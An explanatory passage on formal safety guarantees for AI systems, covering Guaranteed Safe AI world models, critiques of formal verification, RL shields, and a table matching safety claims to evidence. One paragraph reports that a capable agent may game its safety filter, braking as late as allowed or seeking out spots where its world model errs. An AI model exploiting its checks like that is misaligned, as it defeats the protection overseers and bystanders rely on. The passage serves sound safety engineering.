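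Researchers have the same disagreement about advanced AI in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees by combining three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The resulting guarantee has the same structure as a safety filter's, but the world model may have to cover far more than a car and a road.

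In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can build an accurate enough model for the most important hazards. He argues that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world, that threats involving biology or human society are too complex to model precisely enough, and that the necessary data about starting conditions would be very hard to collect.

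Whether it is reasonable to rely on a model depends largely on what the model has to predict. To prove that a DNA synthesis machine will never produce anything harmful, the world model would have to predict the effect of any sequence on the human body, and Dickson's objection seems right in that case. The model would have to cover only the machine and its software to prove that the machine produces only sequences on an approved list. That may be achievable, but it is a smaller claim, because somebody still has to decide what goes on the list and the proof doesn't cover any other machine.

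Supporters of world models can argue, as with conformant models, that an approximate model is acceptable if it allows for its own uncertainty. Both arguments have the same limit, because a model that allows for too much uncertainty leaves no safe actions. A capable agent makes the problem worse. The braking car learns to brake as late as its filter allows, and an agent searching for high reward in a much larger world model may similarly find the places where the model is wrong, even if they are too rare to show up in tests.

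Better AI could make models and proofs much easier to produce. A program can check a finished proof, so people don't have to trust the system that wrote it. But checking whether a model matches a real cell, market or crowd requires measurements, and some of the relevant experiments would themselves be dangerous.

Later work on shields has not settled the dispute. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared in November 2025 and cites the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, still lists obtaining a reliable world model as an open challenge. The experiments in *Robust Shielding* (2026) use tasks such as Pacman, where the researchers knew the finite set of states in advance. For now, the case for world models is strongest where a narrow interface controls what an AI system can do, and weakest where the harm depends on how people or other living things respond.

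### Deciding what to claim

An engineer can work through the following questions separately for each kind of failure, because the same system may allow a hard guarantee against one kind and only test results for another.

1. **How severe is the failure?** A spilled sweet and an injured person belong in different failure sets. The answer determines how low the probability of failure has to be, and whether a claim about averages is acceptable.
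2. **Can someone bound everything that affects it?** The bound should have a source that will still hold after deployment, such as a physical law, a hardware limit or a rule that other software enforces. "We have never seen it happen" is a reason to collect data, not a bound.
3. **How much useful behaviour does the bound rule out?** If the cost is too high, the first remedy is to narrow the operating conditions, for example with a lower speed, a fence or a fixed route. Assuming a more convenient number leaves the real system as it was.
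4. **Is there a safe stop?** The system has to reach it from every state in which the filter might intervene. If it can remain there only for a while, the guarantee has a time limit.
5. **If there is no bound, can trials settle the question?** The rule of three gives the number of clean trials needed, and they have to take place in the conditions of use.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the third question with a drone flying through a grid, where the wind has a 5% chance in each cell of pushing it off course. A shield that allowed no risk over the next 20 steps sent the drone around a building, which lowered its reward. Shields that allowed a risk of 3% or 5% let it fly between the buildings, slightly further from the walls than an unshielded drone. They led to faster learning and higher rewards than no shield or the strictest one. A 3% risk may be acceptable if a crash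 would only damage the parcel, but if the drone might fall on people, the detour is worth the lower reward, and a better route might avoid the buildings altogether.

The answers determine how strong a claim the engineer can make:

| Can the safety-relevant part be bounded? | Other conditions | Wording that the evidence permits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Acceptable cost, lasting safe stop | "Under these conditions, the system never enters the failure set." |
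| Yes | Acceptable cost, but the fallback works only for a limited time | "Under these conditions, the system stays out of the failure set for at least this long." |
| Yes, but the bound is too costly | Narrower conditions make it affordable, and the system can tell when they hold | The same claim, for the narrower conditions only |
| No | Enough independent trials or samples from the conditions of use | "With this confidence, at most this share of runs fails in conditions like those sampled." |
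| No | Too few trials, or conditions that keep changing | "We observed this many failures in this many runs." |

Whether the permitted wording is good enough for deployment depends on how severe a failure could be. An observed failure count may be adequate for a robot that packs sweets. If a system that could kill someone falls in the last row, that is a reason to keep it out of use, or to change its surroundings until a stronger claim is possible.

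The valet-parking car qualifies for the first row if its manufacturer can justify a lower bound on braking and a limit on how suddenly a person can appear. The manufacturer could then claim that, within the car park and at the permitted speed, the car never drives into an object that it has detected in time. The words "that it has detected in time" are necessary unless someone can also bound the errors of the car's sensors. If the evidence for detection comes from 3,000 trials without a failure, the claim about all objects belongs in the fourth row, with a failure probability below about 0.1% per encounter at 95% confidence, and the proof about braking doesn't lower that bound.
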